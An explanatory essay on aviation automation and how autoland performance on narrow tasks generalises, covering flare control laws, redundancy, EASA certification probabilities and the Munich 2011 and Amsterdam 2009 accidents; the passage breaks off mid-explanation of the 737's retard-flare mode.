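# How autonomous systems' performance on narrow piloting tasks generalises to wider operation

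## What a narrow piloting task is and what it means to widen it

An autopilot controls the path of a vehicle without a person's constant attention. The American firm Sperry built one for aircraft in 1912, which kept the aeroplane straight and level on a compass course. Later systems took over more of the flight, and since the 1960s some airliners have had autoland, a system that flies the approach, the flare (slowing the descent just before touchdown) and the touchdown itself, normally with the pilots monitoring. More recently, learned controllers have flown racing drones faster than human champions, and driverless taxis have begun to carry passengers in some cities. Each of these machines does a particular job in particular circumstances. A machine generalises when it keeps up its performance in conditions, or on tasks, that it was not built, trained or tested for. Anyone who has to approve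 such a machine or ride in one needs to know how much generalisation to expect from good results on a narrow job.

*Blind Landing* (Charnley, 1959) described an automatic landing system that the Blind Landing Experimental Unit, a British government research group, had flown in all weathers. The system landed much better than pilots did by hand in good visibility. Nearly seventy years later, large airliners still carry two pilots. European rules require at least two, and a modest proposal to relax them has stalled. According to a study for the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, aircraft manufacturers argued that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to fly long stretches of the cruise while the other sleeps. The research did not support their argument. *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (AIN, June 2025) reported the agency's conclusion that it would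 need more research and new technology before it could recommend the change.

An autopilot can land an airliner in fog too thick for a pilot to land in, but regulators do not yet let one pilot fly alone with the autopilot at 35,000 feet. Trusting the autopilot to land and requiring a second pilot at altitude are both reasonable, because the landing results and the crew rule concern different things.

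### The parts of a control task

A control task has a goal, inputs the system senses, actions it can take to change its path, and disturbances that push it off that path. It also has a fallback, which is whoever or whatever takes over when the system fails or leaves the conditions it can handle.

In an automatic landing on an equipped runway, for example, the goal is to touch down within a set stretch of the runway, close to the centreline and at a low rate of descent. Most of the inputs come by radio. The instrument landing system (ILS) sends two beams from the ground. The localiser shows how far the aircraft is left or right of the centreline, and the glideslope shows how far it is above or below the descent path. A radio altimeter on board measures height by reflecting radio waves off the ground. The actions are movements of the control surfaces and throttles. Wind is the main disturbance,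 though another aircraft taxiing nearby can also distort the localiser beam. The computer repeatedly compares where the aircraft is with where it should be and moves the controls to reduce the difference. If a component breaks, a duplicate may carry on, or the pilots take over and either land by hand or climb away for another attempt.

Much lies outside this loop. Before it starts, people choose the airport, check the fuel and the weather, and get permission to land. Controllers keep other traffic clear of the beams. The task ends on the runway. International rules define a category for landing with no visibility at all, but airlines do not use it because the pilots would still have to taxi to the gate.

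Fog takes away a human pilot's main input, the view of the runway, but does not affect the radio beams that an automatic landing system follows. Fog is therefore hardly a difficult condition for the system, although a gusty crosswind on a clear afternoon may be. Human difficulty is a poor guide to what is difficult for a system with different sensors, and the system's success in conditions that people find frightening may involve no generalisation.

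Even a small extension of the loop can need new parts. *B.L.E.U. Demonstration*, a 1958 press brief from BLEU, reports that civil autopilots at the time could follow radio beams down to about 150 feet above the ground, and from there the pilot had to look out of the window. The system Charnley described covered the remaining 150 feet with two further sources of guidance, a magnetic cable on the ground and a radio altimeter, because flying the earlier part more accurately was not enough to automate the last few seconds of the landing.

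A system's operating domain is the set of conditions for which engineers designed it and in which regulators approve its use. For autoland on the Boeing 747-400, the domain includes headwinds up to 25 knots, tailwinds up to 10 and crosswinds up to 25, or crosswinds up to only 5 with one engine out. For road vehicles, the usual reference is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary engineering standard that uses the term "operational design domain". The limits can concern weather, geography, time of day, traffic or the road itself. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that works only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour.

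The edge of a domain can be less clear than such a list suggests. In another example from the same standard, a motorway system that needs clear lane lines meets a short stretch where they are hidden. It uses its map and the vehicle ahead to keep driving until the lines reappear. Later the lines disappear for longer, and the system requests that the driver take over. The standard leaves it to the system to determine when a temporary change has become serious enough to hand over control. Recognising the edge of the domain is therefore an additional task, and a system that drives excellently when it can detect the lines can still be bad at noticing that it has lost them.

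### Four ways to widen the task

People who say a machine "can fly" or "can drive" may mean any of four extensions of a narrow task, and there is a different kind of evidence for each.

The mildest way to widen a task is to keep the task itself the same and make the conditions harder. For example, an autoland system that lands reliably in steady wind might have to land in gusts, with the same runway, guidance beams and goal. Engineers at least know what to measure, and they can often increase the difficulty gradually.

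Adding tasks is a bigger step, especially when the system must also choose among them. Emergency autoland, which lands a small aircraft when its pilot can no longer fly, must first pick an airport by weighing runway length, weather and fuel. If it picks badly, it fails the wider task even if the touchdown is perfect. Showing that a system can track a beam accurately is not evidence that it can make this choice well.

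A third extension changes the site, the vehicle, or the other people using the road or the air. A drone that has learned one race course may face a different arrangement of gates, and a robotaxi company may open in a second city, where the junctions are new and drivers have different habits. The task description can stay the same even when nearly everything the sensors pick up has changed.

Finally, an operator can remove the human fallback. The vehicle, weather and route need not change, so on a normal day the operation looks the same. The cruise proposal is an example. EASA found that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, one pilot in the cruise could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as two. It listed the main concerns: detecting that a pilot has become incapacitated, fatigue and drowsiness, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checks between pilots,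 and physiological needs (a lone pilot cannot leave for the toilet). All five concern what the second pilot contributed, rather than how accurately the autopilot holds height and heading. The finding is weaker than proof of danger, because a failure to demonstrate equal safety leaves open whether there is a difference and how large it is.

Experience with aircraft that one pilot already flies is open to dispute too. In September 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the American aviation regulator, the FAA, was ending exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain older Citation business jets that otherwise need two. Two groups representing operators and pilots have questioned the decision and asked the FAA to release the data behind it. Even full accident records could not easily separate the effect of flying with one pilot from other differences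 between people who fly alone and those who fly in pairs. The decision also concerns small jets and does not carry over to airliners.

The later sections group the evidence on aircraft, drones and cars by these four kinds of widening: harder conditions, more tasks, new surroundings and no human fallback. Real projects often combine them. Emergency autoland has to choose an airport as well as land, with no pilot to take over, and a robotaxi that moves to a snowy city faces both new streets and harder weather. When such a system performs poorly, it can take some work to find out which change was responsible.

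### Precision and rare failures

The 1959 landing results were about precision, meaning how close to the intended point and how gently the aircraft comes down on a typical landing. Safety depends much more on reliability in rare cases, and a machine can be more precise but less reliable.

In an invented example, a machine and a pilot each make 100,000 landings. The machine touches down 10 metres from the aiming point on all but ten of them. On those ten, a false height reading brings it down 1,000 metres away, short of the runway. The pilot misses by 50 metres on every landing except one, which also ends 1,000 metres short. The machine's average miss is about 10.1 metres and the pilot's about 50.0, so the machine is five times as precise, but it crashes ten times as often. The ten crashes add only about ten centimetres to the machine's average, so nobody would notice them from the average.

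Precision still matters to safety, because a system whose touchdowns scatter widely will occasionally miss the runway, and less scatter makes that rarer. But the crashes in the example come from a fault rather than from ordinary scatter. The fault is absent from the other 99,990 landings, so measuring those landings would not reveal how often it occurs.

The people who built the early systems knew this. After reporting the excellent landings, Charnley called safety and reliability the outstanding problem for civil use. In the same year Fearnside (1959), in *Instrumental and Automatic Control for Approach and Landing*, drew on the record of autopilots in airline service and concluded that an autopilot with a single channel (one chain of sensors, computer and actuators) could not make scheduled automatic landing acceptably safe. He thought an autopilot with several channels could, and one was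 under development. Fearnside worked for a maker of aircraft instruments, so he was not a disinterested judge of the remedy, but his diagnosis agrees with Charnley's. Extra channels are meant to deal with the failure of one of them, and need not make the typical landing more accurate.

Rare failures also cause problems when the mix of situations changes. Distribution shift is a difference between the mix in testing or training and the mix in use. The overall failure rate is the sum of *w* × *r* over all kinds of situation, where *w* is the share of landings that take place in each kind and *r* is the machine's failure rate in that kind.

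Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a system fails once in 10,000 landings in steady wind and once in 100 in gusts. The test programme has gusts on 1% of landings:

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002, or one failure in about 5,000 landings.

An airline then buys the system for a windy coast, where gusts affect 20% of landings:

0.80 × 0.0001 + 0.20 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0021, or one failure in about 480.

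The failure rate has grown tenfold, though the machine is the same and no situation is new to it. This is the easier case, because anyone who knows the two separate rates can work out the new overall rate in advance. In the harder case, the place of use contains a kind of situation that never came up in testing. The failure rate for that situation is unknown, so the new overall rate can't be calculated.

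### Who takes over, and the levels of driving automation

A fallback, which can be a person or another part of the machine, needs a target state. For road vehicles this is often the minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition to which a person or the automated system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car with a failing computer might pull onto the shoulder, put on its hazard lights and wait, or in a worse case stop in its lane. An aircraft in the air has no such option. Its closest equivalent is being stopped on a runway, so its fallback includes a landing.

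Under the standard, driving and fallback are distinct functions, and a system that can perform one cannot necessarily perform the other. A system may drive well through a motorway traffic jam but be unable to get round a crash scene. Good driving within the domain is therefore weak evidence of how the system will perform at the domain's edge.

SAE's six levels of driving automation follow from this division of work. At Level 0 the driver does everything, perhaps with momentary help such as emergency braking. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed continuously, and at Level 2 it handles both, but the driver must still watch the road and correct whatever the system misses. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its operating domain. The person may stop supervising but has to take over on request, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after asking.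 A Level 4 system, also within a limited domain, performs the fallback too, reaching a minimal risk condition without anyone's help. Level 5 widens the domain to all conditions that a typically skilled human driver could manage.

Responsibility thus passes from person to machine in two stages. At Level 3 the system becomes responsible for watching the road, and at Level 4 it also becomes responsible for making the car safe if something goes wrong. Some Level 3 systems can stop safely by themselves when there is an empty shoulder, but they are not Level 4, because a Level 4 system must also cope without one. "Responsibility" here refers to who is supposed to act. The standard describes its levels as technical rather than legal, and they do not determine who pays for a crash.

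According to SAE International, the levels describe the role that each party is expected to play, not necessarily how well either plays it. A driver who ignores the road at Level 1 is still the driver. The manufacturer sets both the level and the domain, and observing the car on the road cannot establish the level, because it depends on what the designers intended. A company that calls its system Level 4 has stated that nobody else needs to be ready to take over, but it has not thereby shown that this is safe.

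SAE wrote the scheme for road vehicles, but it can be roughly applied to aircraft. Airliner autoland is closest to Level 2 because two pilots monitor it and are ready to take control. Emergency autoland in a small aeroplane has a role more like Level 4 because the only pilot may be unconscious. This would be true even if the emergency system landed less smoothly than the airliner's.

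## How automatic landing works and how it is shown to be reliable

Britain formed the Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) just after the Second World War, during which bomber crews had sometimes returned to find every airfield within reach under fog. In *Recent Progress in All-Weather Landing Techniques*, McManus wrote that the unit found in its early years that a modestly extended version of an ordinary autopilot could land an aircraft if it also had a radio altimeter and an autothrottle, which moves the throttles to hold a chosen airspeed. McManus worked for Hawker Siddeley, which made the Trident, the first airliner to use the system with passengers aboard.

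Guidance close to the ground took longer to develop. BLEU made thousands of landings with its magnetic cables, but the cables were about a mile long and most airports had no room for them. By the early 1960s, new transmitter aerials had made the localiser accurate enough to replace the cables.

British European Airways, whose home base at Heathrow could close for days in fog, brought the system into service one function at a time. On early passenger flights, the pilots had the runway in view, and the autopilot controlled only the flare while a pilot steered left and right by hand. Engineers then added throttle control, and later let the autopilot steer for longer and longer. A Trident made its first automatic landing at a research airfield in March 1964, and the first with passengers on 10 June 1965, on a flight from Paris to Heathrow. The Trident did not get approval for landings in dense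 fog until 1972, by which time each function had a record in clear weather, with a pilot ready to take over.

### From the localiser to the last 50 feet

Following one landing shows why the system works and how little it takes to upset it. *Avionics Requirements for All Weather Landing of Advanced SST's* (Osder, 1967) describes the sequence for the jets of the time. Osder, who worked for the autopilot maker Sperry, wrote the report for NASA, which wanted to know what supersonic airliners would need. The phases are much the same today, though details vary between systems.

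About nine nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft turns onto the localiser beam, which narrows towards the runway. In Osder's example, the beam extends 4,100 feet to either side of the centreline at 12 nautical miles from the transmitter and half that at 6. An aircraft flying at 160 knots and banking at 30 degrees needs at least 3,000 feet of sideways room to turn through a right angle. If it meets the beam at a right angle 6 miles out, it will overshoot the centreline however good the autopilot is. Air traffic controllers often want aircraft to join the beam close to the runway to save time, but they have to respect this limit.

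Once on the beam, the autopilot keeps the aircraft near the centreline by banking it. If *y* is the distance from the centreline, a typical steering law is:

bank angle = *K* × (*y* + 40 × rate of change of *y* + a small multiple of the accumulated *y*)

Banking makes an aircraft accelerate sideways. If the autopilot used only the first term, the aircraft would still be moving quickly sideways when it reached the centreline and would keep overshooting from one side to the other. The second term reduces the bank as the aircraft approaches the centreline.

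The third term deals with crosswinds. Many autopilots of the 1960s estimated the rate of change of *y* from the aircraft's heading, assuming that an aircraft whose nose points away from the runway direction is drifting off the centreline. This assumption fails in a crosswind, because the nose has to point into the wind for the aircraft to travel straight. Osder calculated the effect at a speed of 160 knots (270 feet per second) and a nose angle of 10 degrees (0.1745 radians). The false signal is equivalent to 270 × 0.1745 × 40, or about 1,890 feet. Without the accumulated term, the autopilot would settle that far to one side of the centreline, which is the edge of the beam at five nautical miles from the transmitter. The accumulated term grows for as long as the aircraft is off to one side, until it cancels the false signal. However, it acts slowly and can set up a swing that takes several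 minutes, which is longer than the rest of the approach.

Every such term fixes one problem but makes another worse. Bleeg, Tisdale and Vircks (1972), in *Inertially Augmented Automatic Landing System*, compared three sets of control laws for the FAA, first on a simulator and then on a Boeing 727. In the oldest design, the heading signal damped the swings well, but when the crosswind changed during the descent, the aircraft wandered 21.5 feet with the signal and 4 feet without it. The two newer designs avoided much of this trade-off by taking the aircraft's motion from an inertial navigation system, which measures acceleration on board and needs no beam.

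The aircraft then meets the glideslope and descends at about 10 to 12 feet per second, while the autothrottle holds its speed. The glideslope beam also narrows towards its transmitter, so it is narrow near the ground, where accuracy matters most. On a three-degree slope, an aircraft at 50 feet is outside the beam if it is just 12 feet too high or too low. A given error in feet therefore produces a larger signal as the aircraft descends, and an autopilot that kept responding in the same proportion would make increasingly violent corrections. To prevent this, designers reduce the response during the descent, often according to the radio altimeter, and bring it to zero at around 50 feet, so the glideslope plays no part in the touchdown. The aircraft may then hold its nose at the same angle for a second or two.

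### The flare

Below 50 feet the autopilot relies on the radio altimeter and aims for a rate of descent that gets smaller as the height does. With the height *h* in feet and time in seconds, a simple flare law is:

sink rate = *h*/5 + 2

At 50 feet the aircraft should be sinking at 12 feet per second, and at the ground at 2. Solving the equation gives the height after *t* seconds:

*h* = 60e^(−*t*/5) − 10

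The height reaches zero when *t* = 5 ln 6, or about 9 seconds. At 236 feet per second (140 knots), the aircraft covers about 2,100 feet in that time. The law includes the 2 because without it the sink rate would approach zero along with the height, and in theory the wheels would never touch the runway.

Suppose the altimeter reads 10 feet too high. The flare starts when the reading is 50 feet, but the true height is 40. The autopilot then holds a sink rate of *h*/5 + 4 feet per second at a true height of *h* feet, so the aircraft hits the runway at 4 feet per second, twice the intended rate. It lands about 1,500 feet beyond the point where its true height was 50 feet, which is about 600 feet short of the intended touchdown point.

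If the altimeter reads 10 feet too low, the true sink rate becomes just *h*/5 and the aircraft floats. After 20 seconds it is still about a foot above the runway and has travelled nearly 5,000 feet, although in reality it would slow down and land sooner. It therefore risks running out of runway, whereas reading 10 feet too high leads to a firm landing.

Wind changes the distance too. If the flare still takes 9 seconds, a 20-knot tailwind carries the aircraft about 300 feet further. In a flight log entry for 17 March 1958, a BLEU engineer noted a "pronounced float" in a tailwind of 20 to 25 knots.

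This simplified calculation assumes level ground, constant speed and an aircraft that reaches the commanded sink rate instantly. Osder gave a very similar law for real systems, starting at 40 feet with a final sink rate of 1.5 feet per second, but he thought no such law could work well alone. A large jet under tight automatic control takes about 10 seconds to settle after a disturbance. At 120 knots it travels about 2,030 feet in that time, which is roughly the length of the whole flare. An autopilot that only corrected errors after they appeared would therefore still be correcting them at touchdown.

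A human pilot pulls the nose up at about the right moment, without waiting for an error, and then makes small adjustments. Most automatic systems copy this with a stored nose-up command, and the flare law corrects the remaining error. The right stored command depends on the aircraft's speed, sink rate and height when the flare begins, so a good touchdown depends on the approach bringing the aircraft to nearly the same state every time. Much of the precision therefore comes from keeping the starting conditions alike, though I would not exactly call that a weakness.

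Ground effect, the extra lift a wing produces close to the ground, also helps. In simulations of the Boeing 727, the flare law without a stored command reduced the sink rate from 8.5 feet per second to a comfortable 1.5 when ground effect was included, but only to 6.0 when it was left out. Later flight measurements showed that the early figures for ground effect had been somewhat optimistic. The same flare law would land harder on an aircraft with a weaker ground effect, so engineers cannot simply move it from one type to another.

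A radio altimeter measures the height above whatever is directly below, which may be a hillside or the sea, so uneven ground before the runway can cause errors in an automatic landing. Osder gave the example of an approach to Pittsburgh, where the terrain made the aircraft appear to be sinking too fast just before the flare. The computer smooths its estimate of sink rate over a second or more, so the error persists after the ground levels out. In his analysis of two flare computer designs, the terrain caused an unwanted nose-down command in one and an unwanted nose-up command in the other. An international aviation meeting had already recommended avoiding changes in ground slope from the point where an aircraft on the glideslope would be 75 feet up. Osder also remarked that longer and wider runways could be an alternative to better electronics, since they would ease many of the problems.

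### Drift, touchdown and roll-out

In a crosswind, the aircraft approaches the runway with its nose pointing partly into the wind. Touching down at that angle would put a heavy sideways load on the wheels. One solution is to use the rudder to line the nose up with the runway at a height of about 8 feet. The timing is delicate because the wind starts to push the aircraft across the runway as soon as the nose is straight.

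Under the flare law above, the last 8 feet take about 2.9 seconds. If the altimeter reads 2 feet too high, the swing starts late and the aircraft has about 2.0 seconds to complete it. If it reads 2 feet too low, the aircraft has about 4.1 seconds and spends the extra time drifting sideways. Osder gave this sensitivity as one reason many engineers at the time wanted pilots to do the job by hand. The alternative is to line up the nose earlier and fly with one wing slightly low, so the aircraft slips sideways against the wind and lands on one wheel first. That avoids the last-second swing, but it takes more computing, and too much bank could scrape an engine on the runway.

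The localiser's transmitter stands beyond the far end of the runway, so its beam can still guide the aircraft after touchdown. In the thickest fog the system keeps following the beam, steering with the rudder and, on some aircraft, the nosewheel. A beam fault can therefore cause an accident even when the aircraft is on the ground.

### Surviving a failure

All of this depends on the equipment working. The early BLEU system had a single channel, and a fault in it at 30 feet in fog would have left the pilots a few seconds to take over without seeing the runway. Some autopilots are fail-passive, meaning that they disconnect after a fault without jerking the aircraft off its path. That is good enough if the pilots can see to land or have room to climb away. For denser fog, designers wanted fail-operational systems, which could complete the landing after any single failure.

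The Trident did this with three channels, a design known as triplex. Each channel had its own chain of equipment and applied its own force to the controls. If one channel differed from the other two, a torque switch disconnected it, and the other two finished the landing. The system needed three channels because a difference between only two would not show which was faulty.

The Vickers VC10 and, later, Concorde used another arrangement, called dual-dual, which had two autopilots. Each checked itself by comparing duplicated calculations, so no vote between the two was needed. When the results within one autopilot disagreed, it dropped out and the other took over.

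Some invented numbers show the attraction of extra channels. Suppose that each of three channels fails during the landing once in 100,000 times, and that the failures are independent. The chance that at least two fail on the same landing is about:

3 × (1/100,000)² = 3 in 10 billion

But suppose also that a single cause, such as a shared electrical fault, knocks out all three channels once in 100 million landings. That is still more than thirty times as likely as the independent failures, and adding a fourth channel would not make it less likely. Voting also doesn't help when working sensors depend on the same wrong assumption. Over the Pittsburgh hillside, three working altimeters would give matching but misleading readings.

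A system with three channels has three times as many chances of a breakdown as a system with one, and early Trident systems had "nuisance disconnects" when nothing serious was wrong. Osder pointed out that monitoring equipment was sometimes more complex than the equipment it monitored, so designers could make a system safer but less reliable.

The British approach was to automate the whole landing, protect it with redundancy and have the pilots monitor it, whereas many Americans preferred to keep the pilot actively in control, with equipment to help abandon a bad landing. One compromise let the pilot nudge the autopilot through the control wheel. Osder was sceptical of it because a working autopilot needs no nudging, and a faulty one may have failed in the part that carries the pilot's correction. In 1961 the FAA sent an aircraft to Britain for trials of the BLEU system, and afterwards it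 came to favour full automation.

How reliable an automatic landing system has to be depends on how much the pilots can do. Bleeg and colleagues required 95% of automatic approaches to be good in Category II, where visibility is poor but pilots have some view of the runway before landing. In Category III, where fog may hide the runway until touchdown or beyond, they required 99.9999%. The aircraft, the runway and the standard for a good approach were the same in both. But pilots in thicker fog are less able to notice and correct a bad approach, so the permitted share of bad approaches fell from one in 20 to one in a million. Few documents quantify the value of a human fallback so plainly, although the two percentages were targets the engineers chose, not measurements of how often pilots rescue a bad approach.

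### The European performance rule

Modern certification uses numbers of the same kind. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), part of the European specifications for all-weather operations (CS-AWO), defines a box on the runway in which the aircraft must land, and limits how hard it may land and how far it may bank. The manufacturer must show that landings outside these limits are very unlikely. EASA normally accepts the probabilities below.

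| Outcome to avoid | All variables in their expected mix | One variable at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m past the start of the runway | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touchdown too far along | 1 in 1,000,000 (beyond 823 m) | 1 in 100,000 (beyond 914 m) |
| Outer wheels more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m runway | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Load on the structure above its limit | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
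| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

In the flare calculation, an aircraft crosses the start of the runway at 50 feet and, with a normal flare, lands about 640 metres along it, well inside the box. If the altimeter reads 10 feet too high, the aircraft lands at about 450 metres, also inside the box, with a sink rate of 4 feet per second, well below the 10 that EASA accepts for the load limit. If the altimeter reads 10 feet too low, the aircraft is still about 5 feet up when it passes the 823-metre mark.

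The variables that a manufacturer must consider include the flap setting, landing weight, centre of gravity, wind, turbulence, wind shear (a change of wind along the path), the characteristics of the radio beams, and the tolerances of the system itself. For the middle column, the manufacturer lets all of these vary as they would in service. For the right-hand column, the manufacturer fixes one at its least favourable value and lets the rest vary. When that variable is the wind, the permitted probability also depends on how common such winds are.

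The right-hand column gives some protection against distribution shift. If an airline always lands at the heaviest permitted weight, its landings do not match the expected mix, but the rule still caps its risk at about ten times the average. The table sets no such cap for when two variables are at their worst at the same time.

A similar allowance applies to individual runways. The average covers all the runways the aircraft might use, so it could be low even if a few of them are bad. When a manufacturer assesses a single runway, EASA lets it use the right-hand column as the test, so a runway may be ten times as risky as the average and still be acceptable.

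These rates are too low to measure directly in test flights. The manufacturer therefore simulates landings on a computer under reasonable combinations of the variables, and uses test flights to check that the simulation matches the real aircraft. EASA notes that these test flight programmes have typically used 100 landings, which is far too few to prove a rate of one in a million.

A rough calculation shows how much the argument depends on the simulation. If touchdown points follow a bell curve centred on the box, the standard deviation must be about 80 metres for the chances of landing short and of landing long to be one in a million each. A hundred landings would give a decent estimate of that spread, but almost no evidence about whether the bell curve still holds nearly five standard deviations from the middle, where the accidents happen.

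The rule also limits how far a manufacturer may extrapolate from its test flights. The flights should reach the full steady wind for which the manufacturer wants approval. If suitable winds do not occur, EASA may accept at least four landings at 80% of the limit or more, provided that the aircraft had control to spare and the simulation matched the flights. Test crews also make some landings with deliberate errors, such as approaching 5 knots too slow or 10 knots too fast.

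For airports at high elevation, where the air is thinner, manufacturers can use simulation to extend flight-test results to higher elevations, but by less as the test elevation rises. With simulation, tests at sea level can support approval up to 5,500 feet, tests at 5,000 feet up to 8,000, and tests at 9,000 feet up to 10,000. At 11,000 feet and above, simulation does not count towards approval and the manufacturer must fly the tests at the full elevation. I find this the clearest statement in the rule about generalisation, because it allows reliance on simulation near the tested conditions and narrows that range as the conditions get harder.

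Automatic landing with a failed engine needs separate evidence. If the aircraft flies the approach in its usual configuration, 10 to 15 further landings are typically enough. EASA does not require an assessment of a second engine failure.

Under these rules, a system whose touchdown point varies less can also use shorter runways. To calculate the runway length needed for an automatic landing, the manufacturer can take the average touchdown point, add three standard deviations, and increase the result by 15%. It then adds the stopping distance, also increased by 15%.

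### What keeps the task narrow

The certificate covers only landings within stated limits. If the system meets the requirements only up to a certain wind, elevation or ground slope, the manufacturer writes that limit into the flight manual, and crews must keep to it. The Boeing 747-400, for example, has such limits for wind. Designers restrict how quickly and how far the autopilot may move the aircraft, which gives a smooth ride in steady air but makes the autopilot less able to handle gusts.

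Each runway needs individual attention because of the ground in front of it. EASA's list of features at airports used for automatic landing includes a hilltop runway with a 12.5% slope leading up to it and a sea wall that rises 6 metres just before the runway. Manufacturers have to examine how profiles like these affect the altimeter and the flare.

Keeping other traffic clear of the radio beams matters most in fog, when the pilots cannot see the runway, but it means the airport handles fewer flights. The ground equipment must also meet a higher standard than usual, and the crew needs special training, partly to recognise faults on the ground as well as in the aircraft. The pilots may use the system to land in fog only if the aircraft, the airport and the crew all have approval.

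When an airliner lands itself in fog, much of the work has gone into making that landing resemble the ones engineers designed the system for. The Trident fleet alone had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service by 1980. Those landings are evidence about the whole arrangement, including the cleared taxiways and the trained crew, so they cannot show how the autopilot would perform without it.

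### Comparisons with pilots

The same arrangement matters for the claim that machines land better than people. Charnley wrote in 1959 that the automatic system "performs the operation much more precisely" than a human pilot. By October 1958 BLEU had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings, mainly in the Canberra, a twin-engined jet, and the Varsity, a larger propeller aircraft. His results for a medium-sized jet came from the Canberra.

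The comparison favoured the pilots in one respect, because they had good visibility while the machine flew in all weathers. But it also favoured the machine, because BLEU's engineers knew their aircraft and airfield and could keep adjusting the system until it landed well. They had made 68 flights with one Canberra before they began to record its automatic landings. An airline cannot retune each aircraft for each runway. I think the claim about precision is believable for the conditions in which BLEU flew. The later service record suggests that the method also worked well at other equipped airports, but none of this shows that the machine was better at landing in general.

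The Moon has no runway, so a pilot or an automated system has to choose where to land. *Examination of human performance during lunar landing* (2010) extrapolated from experimental data to compare pilots with an automated lander. It scored each landing on how close the site was to a point of interest, how safe the site was, and how much fuel the landing used. Overall, the pilots matched or outperformed the automated system in 18% of the relevant cases. They generally did better on safety and closeness but used more fuel. The more weight the scoring gave to fuel, the more it favoured automation, especially when the pilot failed to make a good decision in time.

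Changing the weights can reverse the ranking, even if the flying stays the same. Suppose a pilot scores 0.9 on safety and closeness and 0.4 on fuel, while a machine scores 0.7 and 0.9. If fuel counts for 20% of the total, the pilot wins by 0.80 to 0.74. If it counts for 40%, the machine wins by 0.78 to 0.70. This problem hardly arises when landing on a runway, because the regulator has already defined a good landing and the crew has already chosen where to land.

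## What happens when automatic flight functions act outside their assumptions

An automatic landing depends on an accurate localiser beam and an accurate reading of height above the runway. At Munich in 2011 the beam was wrong for a few seconds, and near Amsterdam in 2009 one of two height readings was wrong for most of a flight. In both cases the automation did what its designers intended, given the information it received. On the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, the designers had changed the purpose of an automatic function, and the assumptions behind its safety no longer held.

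### Munich, 2011: an unprotected beam

Singapore Airlines flight 327, a Boeing 777 from Manchester, reached Munich at midday on 3 November 2011 with 162 people on board. Fog had covered the airport that morning, but visibility had improved to 2,000 metres and the cloud base was at 300 feet. The airport had therefore stopped its fog procedures about an hour earlier. Those procedures keep other traffic from disturbing the localiser.

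The captain chose an automatic landing. His airline's manual recommended one whenever the cloud base was at or below 500 feet or visibility was 2 kilometres or less. Albright, a pilot who wrote a case study of the flight, says many operators now do the same. Munich airport did not start its fog procedures, which protect the beam, until the cloud base came down to about 200 feet or runway visibility fell to 600 metres. In weather between those limits, the airline recommended a landing that relied on an unprotected beam.

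According to the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the crew did not tell the controller that the landing would be automatic, and no international rule required them to. The controller was clearing a queue of departures left over from the fog. When the 777 was about two nautical miles from the runway, a smaller jet, a BAE 146, began to take off from it. It had entered the runway partway along and it climbed slowly, so it passed lower in front of the localiser antenna than earlier departures had and disturbed the beam more.

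International guidance for thick fog says a departing aircraft should pass the antenna before the next arrival descends to 200 feet. The departing BAE 146 flew over the antenna 20 seconds after the landing 777 crossed the start of the runway at 50 feet.

The localiser signal became irregular when the 777 was at about 110 feet. From about 30 feet it falsely showed the aircraft moving to the right of the centreline, so the autopilot banked up to 3.5 degrees left. The left wheels touched down first, at 132 knots. The autopilot then switched to its roll-out mode, which still followed the localiser, and kept steering left. Seven seconds after touchdown the aircraft ran off the runway at 123 knots.

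Several defences had failed by then. The 777 had three localiser receivers, but all three picked up the same false signal, so comparing them did not reveal the error. The disturbance was too short for monitors on the ground to register a fault. The autopilot also had a monitor for this kind of interference, which could make it ignore the beam and hold the aircraft steady using inertial sensors, but the autopilot kept following the beam.

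The pilots were the remaining defence, and they had prepared for a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away). When the aircraft banked, the captain called for the go-around flap setting and, by his account, pressed the buttons that start an automatic go-around. Sounds on the cockpit recording are consistent with his account but don't prove it, and they place the button press at the moment the left wheels touched the runway. The 777 disables the automatic go-around once its computed wheel height is below 2 feet and a sensor on either main landing gear detects weight, so the automatic go-around did not start.

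The captain had expected the autopilot to climb away, and he did not disconnect it. About two seconds after touchdown he pushed the right rudder pedal, which had no effect while the autopilot was engaged. The co-pilot pushed too, and their combined force disengaged the autopilot, but by then the aircraft was on the grass. With the rudder hard over, the 777 swung right by about 40 degrees, crossed the runway and stopped in the grass on the other side. The ground was dry and firm, and nobody was hurt.

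The BFU listed the decision to land automatically first among the immediate causes, although it called that decision understandable. It named the manual's recommendation as the systemic cause. The airline knew about the danger. Its manuals told pilots to guard the controls when the beam was unprotected, and it had circulated an article on the subject published that January by Airservices Australia, the country's air traffic provider. But the pilots noticed the deviation only at about 30 feet, some six seconds before touchdown.

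A radio call would probably have prevented the accident. The air traffic provider said the controller would have held the BAE 146 back if he had known. Restoring the fog procedures would also have been easy, because the waiting aircraft were still at the more distant holding points used in fog. The beam guiding the autopilot would have been better protected in the morning's fog than it was in the clearer weather at midday.

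### Amsterdam, 2009: one altimeter and the wrong mode

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, stalled on its approach to Amsterdam and fell into a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traced the accident to a radio altimeter that showed a height of −8 feet.

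The 737 has two radio altimeters, the captain's on the left and the first officer's on the right. Its autothrottle has a landing mode called "retard flare", which closes the throttles just before the wheels touch. The mode engages below a radio height of 27 feet if the flaps are well extended, the autothrottle is controlling speed, and the aircraft is not holding a selected altitude or moving to one in certain other modes. The designers assumed that an aircraft meeting these conditions was about to touch down.

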